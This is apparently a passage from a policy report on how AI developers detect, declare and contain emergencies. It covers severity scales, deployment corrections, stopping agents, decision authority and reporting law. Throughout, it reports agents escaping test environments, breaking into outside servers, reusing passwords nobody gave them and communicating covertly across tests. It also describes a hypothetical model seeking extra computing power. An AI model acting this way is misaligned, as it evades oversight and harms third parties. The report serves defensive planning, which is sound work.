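They found no consensus about which capabilities could lead to loss of control, how safeguards might interact with those capabilities, or which warning signs are best for detection. Detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little checking by independent evaluators. They also found that developers' published safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and that there was no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that governments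 and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection, and that developers write escalation protocols and train staff to use them.

A company could have had a threshold that it did not publish, but a private threshold doesn't help a government or another developer understand what a declaration means. Later reviews suggest that the gap remains. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 10% for its escalation procedures because the framework said only that senior decision-makers would be involved. In August 2026, the Russian business site Inc. Russia reported on a study of five leading developers, most of which had published no plan for a model that tries to evade human control.

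Capability thresholds are one candidate for the missing trigger. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends that Chinese regulators require them. (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues first released the paper in November 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*.) A developer would announce which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what result would count as crossing a threshold, and which safeguards would follow. It would write this policy as part of the first phase of China's emergency cycle, prevention and preparedness, and run the tests at set intervals as part of the second, monitoring and early warning.

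Capability tests and thresholds do not cover the other two phases, which are response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues suggest measures for both, such as suspending access to a dangerous model and investigating afterwards without assigning blame, but they say they are more interested in preventing disasters than in responding to them.

Their thresholds also cover less of the monitoring phase than they suggest. They describe regular tests as a "real-time indicator" of catastrophic risk, yet if a company tests every three months, its latest result is on average about six weeks old. Many emergencies also depend on what a model is doing, which tests of its capabilities don't measure. OpenAI already knew that its models could hack, and was measuring how well when the models attacked Hugging Face. The staff on call could not have learned from any capability threshold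 that the agents had left the test.

Gomez and colleagues come closer to a usable trigger. They propose that three kinds of event should be escalated immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm: a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. They cite as precedent the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. They think immediate escalation is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the damage.

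Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten documented incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". One of the discarded cases was an allegation that OpenAI did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria were meant to identify incidents that need an international response, so "discard" does not mean that a company should do nothing. A developer needs a much lower threshold for its own response. Ten cases is also a small sample, and Gomez and colleagues concede that other assessors might have judged them differently.

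A developer would be unwise to use a legal definition as its threshold for declaring an emergency. Gomez and colleagues point out that under California's SB 53, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer that waited for such harm would probably have lost its best chance to warn anyone.

### An illustrative severity scale

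Several organisations have proposed severity levels. Chinese guidelines for generative AI services define four, and Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, divides loss of control into "deviation", "bounded" and "strict". These distinctions help analysts compare outcomes, but the person on duty during an incident does not yet know the outcome. They need conditions that they can observe, such as an unexplained password. Nuclear operators use conditions of this kind, called emergency action levels, which are set in advance and binding once observed.

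The scale below is an illustration, and no developer or regulator has adopted it.

| Level | Observable triggers (any one is enough) | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anomaly | Staff cannot explain a serious alert within 30 minutes; a test agent tries to contact a forbidden address | The engineer on duty pauses the session and saves its records |
| 2. Incident | An agent uses a password that nobody gave it; agents in separate tests exchange messages; a model crosses a capability threshold unexpectedly | Staff pause the test or training run and call the incident commander |
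| 3. Emergency | An agent runs code outside its permitted environment; a victim's evidence matches the company's logs; weights are leaving the network; a government orders a withdrawal | The incident commander declares an emergency and calls in the full response team |
| 4. Critical emergency | An agent keeps running after an order to stop; someone outside the company is running a copy of a dangerous model; serious harm outside the company is still growing | The company asks for outside help and warns those at risk |

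None of these triggers requires anyone to prove harm or work out what the model "intended". Two of them, the unexpected test result and the government order, fall outside NIST's definition of an incident. If staff can't tell which of two levels applies, they should choose the higher one. They should lower the level only with positive evidence and a second person's agreement, so that a tired engineer can't close an incident alone.

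On this scale, the agents' message board in June would have been at least a level 2 incident, and the evaluation would have stopped. This is weak evidence that the scale works, because the trigger was written with that case in mind. The next emergency may match none of the triggers, so the incident commander should also be free to declare an emergency on judgement alone.

### Too early or too late?

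Declaring an emergency is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the danger is real, exceeds the cost of a false alarm multiplied by the chance that it isn't. If p is the probability that the danger is real, L the extra harm from waiting and C the cost of a needless declaration, the company should declare when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p > C / (C + L).

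Suppose that pausing a training run for a day costs $2 million, and that waiting would allow $200 million of damage if the danger is real. The company should then pause once the probability of real danger reaches about 1%. If preventing the same damage required withdrawing a product at a cost of $50 million, the probability would have to reach 25%. A single threshold for every response would therefore be too high for the cheap measures or too low for the expensive ones, which is the main argument for a scale with several levels.

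L should include only harm that a smaller step would not prevent. If pausing one session removes the danger, the company gains nothing by withdrawing the product as well. The harm from waiting also depends on the emergency. After an alarming test result, a company that has paused training and locked down the model can take a day to repeat the test, but an agent with administrator access may use that day to switch off the alarms.

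The formula works poorly when the possible harm is enormous. If L is the harm from a global catastrophe, almost any alert justifies almost any response. A company that followed the formula literally would declare emergencies so often that its staff would soon stop believing them. C therefore rises with every false alarm, and it also includes harm to customers who depend on the model.

Missing a real emergency is usually worse than declaring a false one. A company can usually restart a paused test within hours, having lost some computing time, but it can't recall stolen weights or undo a break-in. It should therefore declare lower-level emergencies early and accept that most of these declarations will turn out to be unnecessary. It should have more evidence before withdrawing a product that many people rely on, and it can gather that evidence more safely if it has already paused the suspicious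 sessions.

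## What can a developer do to stop a dangerous model, and what does stopping cost?

Once the incident commander has declared an emergency, the company has to decide how much to switch off. It can often restrict the model instead of withdrawing it entirely. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out the options for models that customers reach through the developer's own systems. A deployment correction changes who can use a released model, or what it can do, in response to a danger found after release.

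They divide the corrections into five groups: restrictions on users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its features or capabilities, restrictions on what customers may use it for, and shutdown. A developer can combine them, for instance by disabling fine-tuning for everyone except outside auditors, who keep the full model. The speeds in the table are rough estimates for a company that has already built and tested the controls.

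| Measure | Speed | Can the company undo it? | Who bears the cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a user or group | Minutes | Easily | Customers blocked by mistake | The attacker opens a new account, or nobody knows who the attacker is |
| Admit only an approved list of users | Minutes to hours | Easily | Every customer who isn't on the list | An attacker takes over an approved account |
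| Limit the number of requests | Minutes | Easily | Heavy users | A single answer is enough to do the harm |
| Switch off a feature, such as web browsing | Minutes to hours | Easily | Customers whose software needs the feature | The danger lies in the model's written answers |
| Filter dangerous answers | Hours, for a new filter | Easily | People with legitimate questions, such as biologists | Users disguise the request or the answer |
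| Retrain the model to refuse | Days to weeks | By going back to the old version | Customers who get worse answers | A new prompt brings out the same capability |
| Forbid a use, such as running a power grid | Hours to announce, longer to enforce | Easily | Customers in that field | The developer can't tell what customers do with the model |
| Withdraw the model | Minutes to hours | Easily, but some customers may not return | Everyone who depends on it | People have already saved the answers or copied the weights |

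Blocking accounts is one of the fastest measures, and limiting requests can give a developer time for analysis, as Neilon wrote for Tech Policy Press (2024). But the measure has to suit the harm. Limiting requests helps against mass phishing, where the damage grows with the number of messages. It does little against a pathogen design, which a user needs to obtain only once, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering answers instead. They also point out that training a model to refuse steers it away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to produce them.

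A company can limit a measure to certain users only if it can identify them. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models. According to *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026), the company disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

### Preparing the measures

O'Brien and colleagues adapt the cybersecurity response cycle to released models and divide it into four stages. In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets the triggers, builds the controls and agrees on backup arrangements with customers. In monitoring and analysis, it detects and triages incidents. In execution, staff alert the authorities and other companies, judge the severity, apply the correction and move critical customers to their backups. Recovery and follow-up includes repairing the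 model, deciding whether to restore it, compensating customers and looking for the root cause. O'Brien and colleagues recommend giving the whole process one clear owner, perhaps a security operations centre, a team that typically works around the clock.

A company should repair a model even when containment fails. For example, if a user has already circulated a pathogen design, disabling the account comes too late, but the next user could do the same with an unrepaired model.

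Some corrections should happen automatically. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a model starts giving customers answers unrelated to their questions. Once customers mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential users. This reduces the damage hours before anyone understands the cause. Staff take until 5 a.m. to conclude that someone has tampered with customers' requests, and only later discover that the model itself did it to get more computing power.

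### Stopping agents and internal models

In 2023 a developer could stop most dangerous uses of a model by cutting off customers' access. An agent, however, can leave behind working passwords, scheduled tasks and stored notes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore warns responders not to assume that replacing the model ends the incident. A replacement might read its predecessor's notes and continue the same task. The paper recommends first revoking the agents' credentials, blocking outgoing traffic, making shared storage read-only and isolating the affected machines, all of which responders can do before they know the cause. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, also recommends freezing task queues.

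A dangerous model may be harder to stop inside the company than outside it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that outside customers usually get metered and logged access with limited permissions. Inside the company, staff can rewrite a model's instructions and change its tools, and agents can start other agents with little human oversight. Blocking one employee's account may therefore stop very little. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends tiers of internal access based on need, which would also let a company withdraw a model from most staff while the people investigating it keep access.

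The main measures are different for a model that is not public, and the developer bears most of the direct cost. The speeds are again rough estimates.

| Measure | Speed | Can the company undo it? | Who bears the cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a training run or test | Seconds to minutes | Yes, from the last saved version | The company, which loses recent work and leaves chips idle | Related runs continue elsewhere |
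| Cut network access | Seconds to minutes | Yes | Staff and services on the same network | The agent has another route out |
| Revoke credentials | Minutes with a complete list, days without one | Yes, by issuing new ones | Staff and programs that share them | The agent has made new accounts, or holds another company's passwords |
| Lock down the weights | Hours | Yes | Researchers who need the model | A copy has already left |
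| Delete the weights | Hours, if staff know where every copy is | No | The company and its investigators | A backup or stolen copy survives |

Raftari (2026) compares the year's incidents at three developers in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* and argues that the team on call needs authority to halt all related runs, since agents in separate runs at OpenAI had shared credentials and techniques. He wants each run to have its own short-lived credentials, so that revoking them doesn't harm other work. He also argues that the controls that stop an agent should run on systems the agent can't reach.

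Even a fast switch may be too slow. Raftari suggests comparing the shortest time an agent needs to do harm with the time it takes to raise an alert and stop the agent. Suppose an agent can log in to an outside company's server 20 seconds after finding a password. If the alert takes 10 seconds, the engineer takes 5 minutes and the switch takes 35 seconds, the agent stops after nearly 6 minutes. Removing the engineer cuts this to 45 seconds, which is still longer than the 20 seconds the agent needs. To prevent the login, the developer would have to block it until a program or person had checked that the target was allowed.

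Deleting the weights is seldom urgent. A model that isn't running can't do anything, and an encrypted copy kept offline is hard to steal. Deleting them also destroys evidence that investigators may need to find the same fault in other models. Deletion makes more sense later, if the company finds no safe use for the model and can't protect it from theft.

### Customers who depend on the model

When a model runs part of a hospital's records system or an emergency call centre, switching it off can hurt people. As fallbacks, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping approved customers on the model, returning them to an earlier one, or replacing the model with ordinary software or human operators. They want developers to warn safety-critical customers first. Developers can notify individual subscribers by email and a public notice.

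Each fallback can fail. If the earlier model has the same flaw, the company may have to withdraw it too. If the earlier model can't process documents as long as the current one can, some customers' software will stop working. Falling back on human operators works only if they still remember how to do the job. O'Brien and colleagues add that in some areas, such as nuclear launch decisions, it may be safer to limit the model's role from the start than to rely on a fallback.

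Contracts need to allow for these measures. A 99.9% uptime guarantee permits about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, so withdrawing a model for a weekend would breach it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend an exception for emergencies, because penalties for downtime could push a developer to restore a dangerous model. They also want contracts to require backup plans for critical uses, and to require partner companies that hold the model's weights to carry out the developer's corrections.

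A contract that requires a hospital to build a backup can protect the developer from a lawsuit, but it doesn't protect patients if the hospital never builds one. The developer could check that critical customers have working backups by switching them over for an hour every few months, on an agreed date.

### Open weights

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework because developers largely can't enforce the restrictions on them. The developer of an open-weight model can stop offering it on its own service and ask download sites to remove it, which may reduce new downloads but doesn't affect existing copies. It can also warn the people the model endangers. If the model is good at exploiting a particular software flaw, helping the software's maker fix the flaw quickly may be the most useful response.

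Cloud companies have more influence over copies of a model that run on their computers. O'Brien and colleagues expect most large-scale use of AI to take place in large data centres, many of which belong to these companies. Cloud companies know how much computing power each customer rents, so they could help trace a harmful service and shut it down. O'Brien and colleagues also propose a direct line between cloud companies and law enforcement. This would do little to stop someone from running a small model at home.

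A dangerous open model can also force a company to withdraw a closed one. In another of the paper's hypothetical cases, people use a leaked model to write prompts that get past a rival developer's filters faster than the developer can fix them. The developer considers continuing to serve only approved customers, but concludes that attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws its own model completely.

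### Copies on other people's machines

If a model is running on computers that its developer doesn't control, the developer can't simply switch it off. Gruetzemacher proposes that responders target what an AI system needs to keep operating, including data centres, networks and electrical power. His framework concerns loss of control in the strict sense, so it doesn't apply to a stolen model that obeys the thief.

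He recommends different responses to accidents and to AI systems that deliberately work against people. For accidents, such as many agents competing for resources faster than anyone can intervene, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people prepare in advance and can reset quickly. A circuit breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected. For a system that resists, he recommends measures that grow more severe in steps. Officials would authorise each step and keep it in force until they had verified that the threat was gone.

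The framework has three classes of containment. Class 0 affects at most a single data centre, and a developer can often carry it out alone. Class 1 restricts parts of networks and cloud computing, which requires cooperation from other companies and governments. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future. As a rough rule, no one should move to a higher class until the damage from the incident is as large as the damage from the containment.

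He suggests restarting systems after containment in a "safe mode" for diagnosis. If nobody can confirm that every copy is gone, the surest remedy is to keep some restrictions indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, though he doubts governments would choose this unless the damage had been close to existential.

Gruetzemacher concedes that the boundaries between his classes are unclear and that he hasn't dealt with international coordination, which a model spread across several countries would require. He also doesn't explain how responders would tell an accident from deliberate resistance. They would need to know early, because he recommends a quick reset after an accident but a long wait if the system is resisting. It is probably safest to use the circuit breaker at once and keep it in place until there is evidence of an accident, although this makes false alarms more disruptive.

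A developer should do everything it can within Class 0 before a model gets out, and know whom to call at the large cloud companies if one does.

### A Friday evening

Suppose that at 6 p.m. on a Friday a researcher reports a prompt that bypasses the safeguards of a widely used model and gets it to write working attacks on the computers that control water treatment plants. The details and figures in this example are invented.

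**6:25 p.m.** The engineer on duty reproduces the attack in an isolated test, and the incident commander declares an emergency. The company's logs show that 12 accounts have used similar prompts. Staff block those accounts and preserve the records.

**7 p.m.** The company filters the prompt and switches off the model's ability to run code. Customers lose some features, but the service continues. Testers start trying to get past the new restrictions, while a second group tries the same attack on the previous model.

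**9 p.m.** Of 50 rewritten prompts, 20 still produce a usable attack, so the restrictions stop about 60% of them. The previous model also ignores its safeguards when given the prompt, but it isn't capable enough to write a working attack.

The commander must now choose between restriction and withdrawal. The company estimates that if it does nothing, there is a 2% chance each hour of an attack that does $500 million of damage, an expected loss of $10 million an hour. Withdrawal would prevent about 95% of that loss, but not all of it, because some attackers have already saved what they need.

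| Option | Expected damage from attacks, per hour | Cost of the measure, per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the restrictions | $4 million | $0.3 million | $4.3 million |
| Withdraw the model, with no replacement | $0.5 million | $3 million | $3.5 million |
| Withdraw it and move customers to the previous model | $0.5 million | $1 million | $1.5 million |

Without a replacement model, the choice is close. Restriction would be cheaper if it stopped more than 68% of attacks, and a test of only 50 prompts can't rule that out (the 95% confidence interval is about 46% to 72%). Letting customers move to the previous model lowers the cost of withdrawing the dangerous one and raises that threshold to 88%, well above the interval, which makes the decision easier.

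**9:15 p.m.** The commander orders the withdrawal. Staff call hospitals, water companies and emergency services first, then switch the other customers to the previous model in groups.

**11 p.m.** Almost everyone has moved back to the previous model, but software at 40 hospitals doesn't work with it. Those hospitals keep the new model overnight, with code execution turned off, access limited to known network addresses, and staff watching their traffic. By morning, most of them have switched to manual procedures.

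By noon on Saturday, engineers have built a better filter that stops all 50 prompts, and the sales department wants the model back. Even if the prompts were a random sample of possible attacks, this result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The engineers also used these prompts to build the filter, so the result is even weaker evidence that it will stop other attacks.

On Sunday evening, outside testers get past the filter by writing the request in another language. Engineers trace both failures to the same fault in how the safeguards read long prompts. They start to repair it, and the model stays off on Monday morning.

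### When is it safe to restart?

A company may stop a model because it suspects danger, but it should have evidence that the model is safe before restarting it. In the earlier example of a $2 million pause, a 1% chance of real danger was enough to justify stopping. If staff then confirm the danger and make a repair that they think is 90% likely to work, a 10% chance of danger remains, which is ten times the chance that justified stopping.

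O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for returning a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. Together with the work on agents, their advice suggests several conditions:

- Staff can explain the cause, and the repair deals with it instead of blocking only the attack they happened to see.
- They have revoked every credential the model held, and rebuilt its stored memories and settings from clean sources.
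- People who didn't design the repair have tried to defeat it, including outside testers in serious cases.
- The incident has become a permanent test that later versions must pass.
- Staff have looked for the same fault in the company's other models.
- The monitoring would notice a repeat, and the means of stopping the model still work.

The company can then restore service to a small share of customers, or restart a few test agents, with some features off. It should write down beforehand what would make it stop again.

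Meeting these conditions can take much longer than the emergency, and the company may never meet them for some models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest decommissioning as an alternative. They also list a moratorium, which keeps a model off until an independent review approves its return.

Developers need to make a separate decision to restart a model, because otherwise restarting tends to happen by default. A two-week pause, for example, ends on schedule whether or not anyone has found the cause. A lack of alerts during the pause is little evidence that the problem is fixed, since a model that is switched off produces none. After OpenAI's agents broke into a shared software store in June 2026, the company removed the affected installation and revoked credentials. It then resumed its hacking tests, and the agents built a new message board out of folder names, as Raftari recounts. Responders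 had dealt with the break-in but not with the agents' ability to communicate across tests.

The people who ran the response may also be poor judges of when to end it, because they are tired, may have designed the repair, and have colleagues waiting for the model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article about Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run, objects that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough and that outsiders can't check the dates. A developer could partly answer this objection by publishing its restart conditions when it stops, so that others could later compare them with the evidence.

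### Is shutdown too costly to be credible?

A company may be able to shut off a model but be afraid to do it. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers depended on either. They worry that companies will hesitate once their models are part of many other products. A company that withdraws a model may also lose customers to a less careful competitor.

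Stopping work on a model can hurt its developer even if nobody outside the company uses it. Anthropic warned investors in its stock market listing filing that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that a six-week delay was "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he published the essay (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This is weak evidence that investors will tolerate pauses, because index funds had to buy the shares that day, according to Tech Trenches.

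Smaller measures and rehearsed fallbacks are the best answer to the objection. In the Friday example, moving customers to the previous model cut the cost of withdrawal from $3 million an hour to $1 million. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that reserves of food and backup power would make a country's leaders more willing to order a costly shutdown. A company that has practised the switch also knows roughly what it will cost. Without that estimate, it may assume the worst and delay.

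Smaller measures carry a risk too, because managers who always have a milder option may keep choosing it, adding one filter after another while the attacks continue. The review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes an Anthropic policy that provides for restricting access in safety emergencies "that cannot otherwise be mitigated". A company that waits to prove that nothing else works may wait too long. It would do better to decide in advance when it will withdraw the model, for example if restrictions don't stop 90% of attacks within three hours.

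Fallbacks also can't stop a developer from losing business to competitors while its model is withdrawn. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could share these losses through a mutual insurance fund, as shipowners do for large losses, with rules to stop careless members from relying on the others to cover them. Fallbacks also don't help much if every recent model has the same flaw, or if customers no longer have staff who can do the work. A threat to withdraw a model is therefore most credible soon after launch. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order reached Anthropic three days after launch. Customers had had little time to build anything around the two models. A developer that wants to be able to withdraw a model a year or more after launch has to pay to keep the older model running and to keep customers practiced at using their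 fallbacks.

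## Who decides in an emergency, and who must be told?

A company with good alarms and a fast switch can still respond late if nobody present has the authority to use the switch. Fire services faced a similar problem during the California wildfires of 1970, when crews from different agencies used incompatible radios and took orders from several chiefs at once. In response, they developed the incident command system, which US agencies now also use for floods and chemical spills. Some software companies have adapted it for outages.

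A single incident commander directs the whole response, and everyone else has a defined role and one supervisor. The first qualified person to arrive takes command and keeps it until someone else formally takes over. A more senior official who arrives later doesn't automatically gain command. At a handover, the outgoing commander briefs the new one, and everyone is told the exact time of the change.

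| Role | At a wildfire | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Incident commander | Sets the goals and approves the plan | Declares the emergency and decides what to stop |
| Operations | Fights the fire | Halts agents, revokes credentials, restricts or withdraws the model |
| Planning | Predicts where the fire will spread | Works out what else the model could reach, and keeps the log |
| Logistics | Supplies food, fuel and equipment | Supplies emergency access, computing power and relief staff |
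| Safety officer | Stops crews from doing something dangerous | Stops a containment step that would hurt people, such as a hospital's patients |
| Liaison | Deals with other agencies | Calls victims, governments, cloud companies and other developers |
| Public information | Briefs the press | Gives customers and the press one consistent account |

In a small incident, one person can hold several of these roles. The commander probably shouldn't be the company's best engineer, who will be busy with the repair. Unlike a wildfire, an agent with access to the company's chat might read the responders' plans, so they need a way to talk to each other that the agent can't reach.

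A commander has to be available at all hours, which means filling 14 shifts a week if each lasts 12 hours. Adding a deputy to each shift, to take over if the commander doesn't answer within a few minutes, raises that to 28. Seven trained people could cover these with four shifts each, and would spend most of that time waiting for a call.

The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security*, part of a comparison of eight developers, includes two companies' accounts of their emergency arrangements. OpenAI reported response leads and on-call rotations across its departments. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported a named incident commander, a round-the-clock roster and a set threshold for starting an emergency response. Neither company specified in its answer what the person on duty may switch off without permission.

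### The power to stop

Leaders can settle this by granting the power in advance, which emergency planners call pre-delegated authority. For example, the engineer on duty might be allowed to pause any test, and the commander to halt any training run, or withdraw any product for up to 72 hours, without asking a commercial executive. After that, the chief executive and a committee of the board would decide what to do, and the model would stay off until they did.

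Waiting for permission can be expensive. In the Friday evening example, keeping the restricted model running cost an expected $2.8 million an hour more than moving customers to its predecessor. If the commander had needed approval from an executive who couldn't be reached for two hours, the delay would have added $5.6 million to the expected cost.

An executive who answers immediately may still be the wrong person to decide alone if stopping the model would make her miss a launch. In the earlier example, a pause costs $2 million and prevents $200 million of damage if the danger is real, so the company should stop once the probability of danger reaches about 1%. But most of that damage would fall on people outside the company. If the executive feels the full cost of the pause but only a tenth of the harm, she compares $2 million with $20 million. Even if she is honest and careful, she would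 then wait until the probability reached about 9%.

The same arithmetic supports the objection that safety staff stop too readily. A safety officer who weighs all of the harm but only a tenth of the cost of a pause would stop when the probability of harm reached about 0.1%. A company run this way would pause constantly, and its engineers might start hiding problems from the safety team.

In this example, stopping too late is the costlier mistake. If the executive carries on at a probability just under 9%, the company is about $16 million worse off on average than if it had paused. If the safety officer pauses at 0.1%, the company is about $1.8 million worse off on average than if it had carried on. Stopping too early would be the costlier mistake for a minor fault in a product with millions of users, because stopping would cost a lot and prevent little harm.

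There is little evidence about which mistake AI companies make more often. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking evaluation continue when they should have stopped it, so taking the power to stop work away from commercial executives would not have prevented that failure. The people who hold this power also need training and clear triggers for when to use it.

A company should probably let any one of several people stop a model but require at least two to restart it. The executive in charge of the launch should be one of those who can stop it, since she may hear about a danger before anyone else. To limit needless pauses, the company can review each one afterwards and adjust the triggers, without punishing whoever ordered it.

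The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI separates these jobs to some extent. Under the text published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, at least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, has to monitor the most serious risks without also running research or product development. A board committee or an independent body oversees the work. However, the code makes executives such as the head of research or the head of product responsible for managing those risks. These provisions don't specify who may stop a model, so a company could follow them and still leave that decision to the person who would lose the most from stopping it.

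California law could make a commander's powers harder to ignore. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. So if the framework gives the commander power to withdraw any product, an executive who blocks a withdrawal may put the company in breach of the law.

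The commander also needs a lawyer and a press officer on the roster. The lawyer tracks reporting deadlines and tells staff which records to preserve. Neither the lawyer nor the press officer should be able to veto stopping a model or warning a victim.

A director should also be on call, so the commander can phone them directly if an executive tries to overrule a stop. SB 53 provides a slower route to the board. It requires large developers to let employees who work on these risks report dangers anonymously, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

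### Whom to call first

While the operations staff are stopping the model, the liaison has to start calling people outside the company, beginning with those who can prevent the most harm with an extra hour's notice. This usually means the victim, who can cancel a stolen password or disconnect a server. Authorities who can help, such as emergency services or a national cybersecurity agency, come next. The liaison should also tell other developers, who may have the same flaw in their own systems, and any customers who may need to switch to a backup. The public can usually wait until the company knows a little more, unless people need to protect themselves.

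The order in which a developer should notify others depends on the emergency. After a theft of model weights, it should tell the government first because there may be no single victim to warn. If someone finds a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards, the developer should tell other developers early because the same prompt may work on their models. It should tell the public late, since publishing the prompt before anyone has a fix would spread it.

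Developers have often been slow to tell anyone. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other companies disclosed several escapes by their agents weeks or months afterwards, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The Australian government was among those who heard late.

A first warning has to go out before the company understands what happened. It should separate what the company knows from what it doesn't, and give the recipient something to do. For example:

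> One of our test agents logged in to your main server at 2:05 p.m. Pacific time, using the account "backup-admin". We stopped it at 2:15. We don't know yet whether it changed anything or used other accounts. Please disable that account now and look for any new ones. We will call again at 5 p.m.

This message leaves out why the agent did it, because investigators may need days to find out and an early guess is likely to be wrong. Promising another call lets the company send an incomplete message now, since the recipient knows when to expect the rest.

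### The legal deadlines

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines as any of the following:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
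- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. This means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.
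- "Loss of control" of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

Under SB 53, property damage from a theft of model weights doesn't trigger an incident report unless the theft leads to a catastrophe. Otherwise, the damage matters only under the separate definition used to protect whistleblowers.

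The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of a critical safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains. The code of practice sets the deadlines for reporting. Signing it is voluntary, but regulators assume that a company following it complies with the law, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta has declined to sign, but the AI Act still applies to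 it.

| Rule | Event | Deadline | The clock starts when the developer | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovers the incident | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovers the danger | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
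| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determines that it has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovers the danger | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
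| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Learns that its model was involved | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Learns that its model was involved | Same |
| EU code | Death | 10 days | Learns that its model was involved | Same |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | Learns that its model was involved | Same |

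The EU deadlines also apply if the developer only thinks it reasonably likely that its model caused the harm. The code allows delays in exceptional circumstances. Developers have longer to report a death than a hack, presumably because it can take longer to establish what part a model played in a death.

All of these deadlines are longer than the one for US nuclear plants, which have 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities after declaring an emergency. In November 2026, experts convened by California's governor proposed cutting the state's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

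The 24-hour duty in the two state laws covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. Apart from deception by a model, each of these requires someone to have suffered harm. Suppose a thief steals the weights of a model that can design nerve agents and announces an attack for tomorrow. Nobody has been hurt yet, so on a literal reading the developer doesn't have to report the theft, though any sensible company would call the police.

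A company also has some freedom to decide when California's reporting period starts, because SB 53 doesn't define "discover". Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies to settle on their own definition. If investigators suspect on Monday that their model caused an incident and prove it the following Monday, the company could claim the later date and gain a week. New York's wording prevents this because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the reporting period.

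### Events that no deadline covers

Some dangerous events probably fall under none of the three sets of rules:

- In the middle of training, a test shows that a model could help build a weapon.
- A prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards spreads online, but nobody has yet done serious harm with it.
- An agent gets out of its test environment and reaches the internet, but doesn't break into anything.
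- A safeguard stops an agent just before it escapes.

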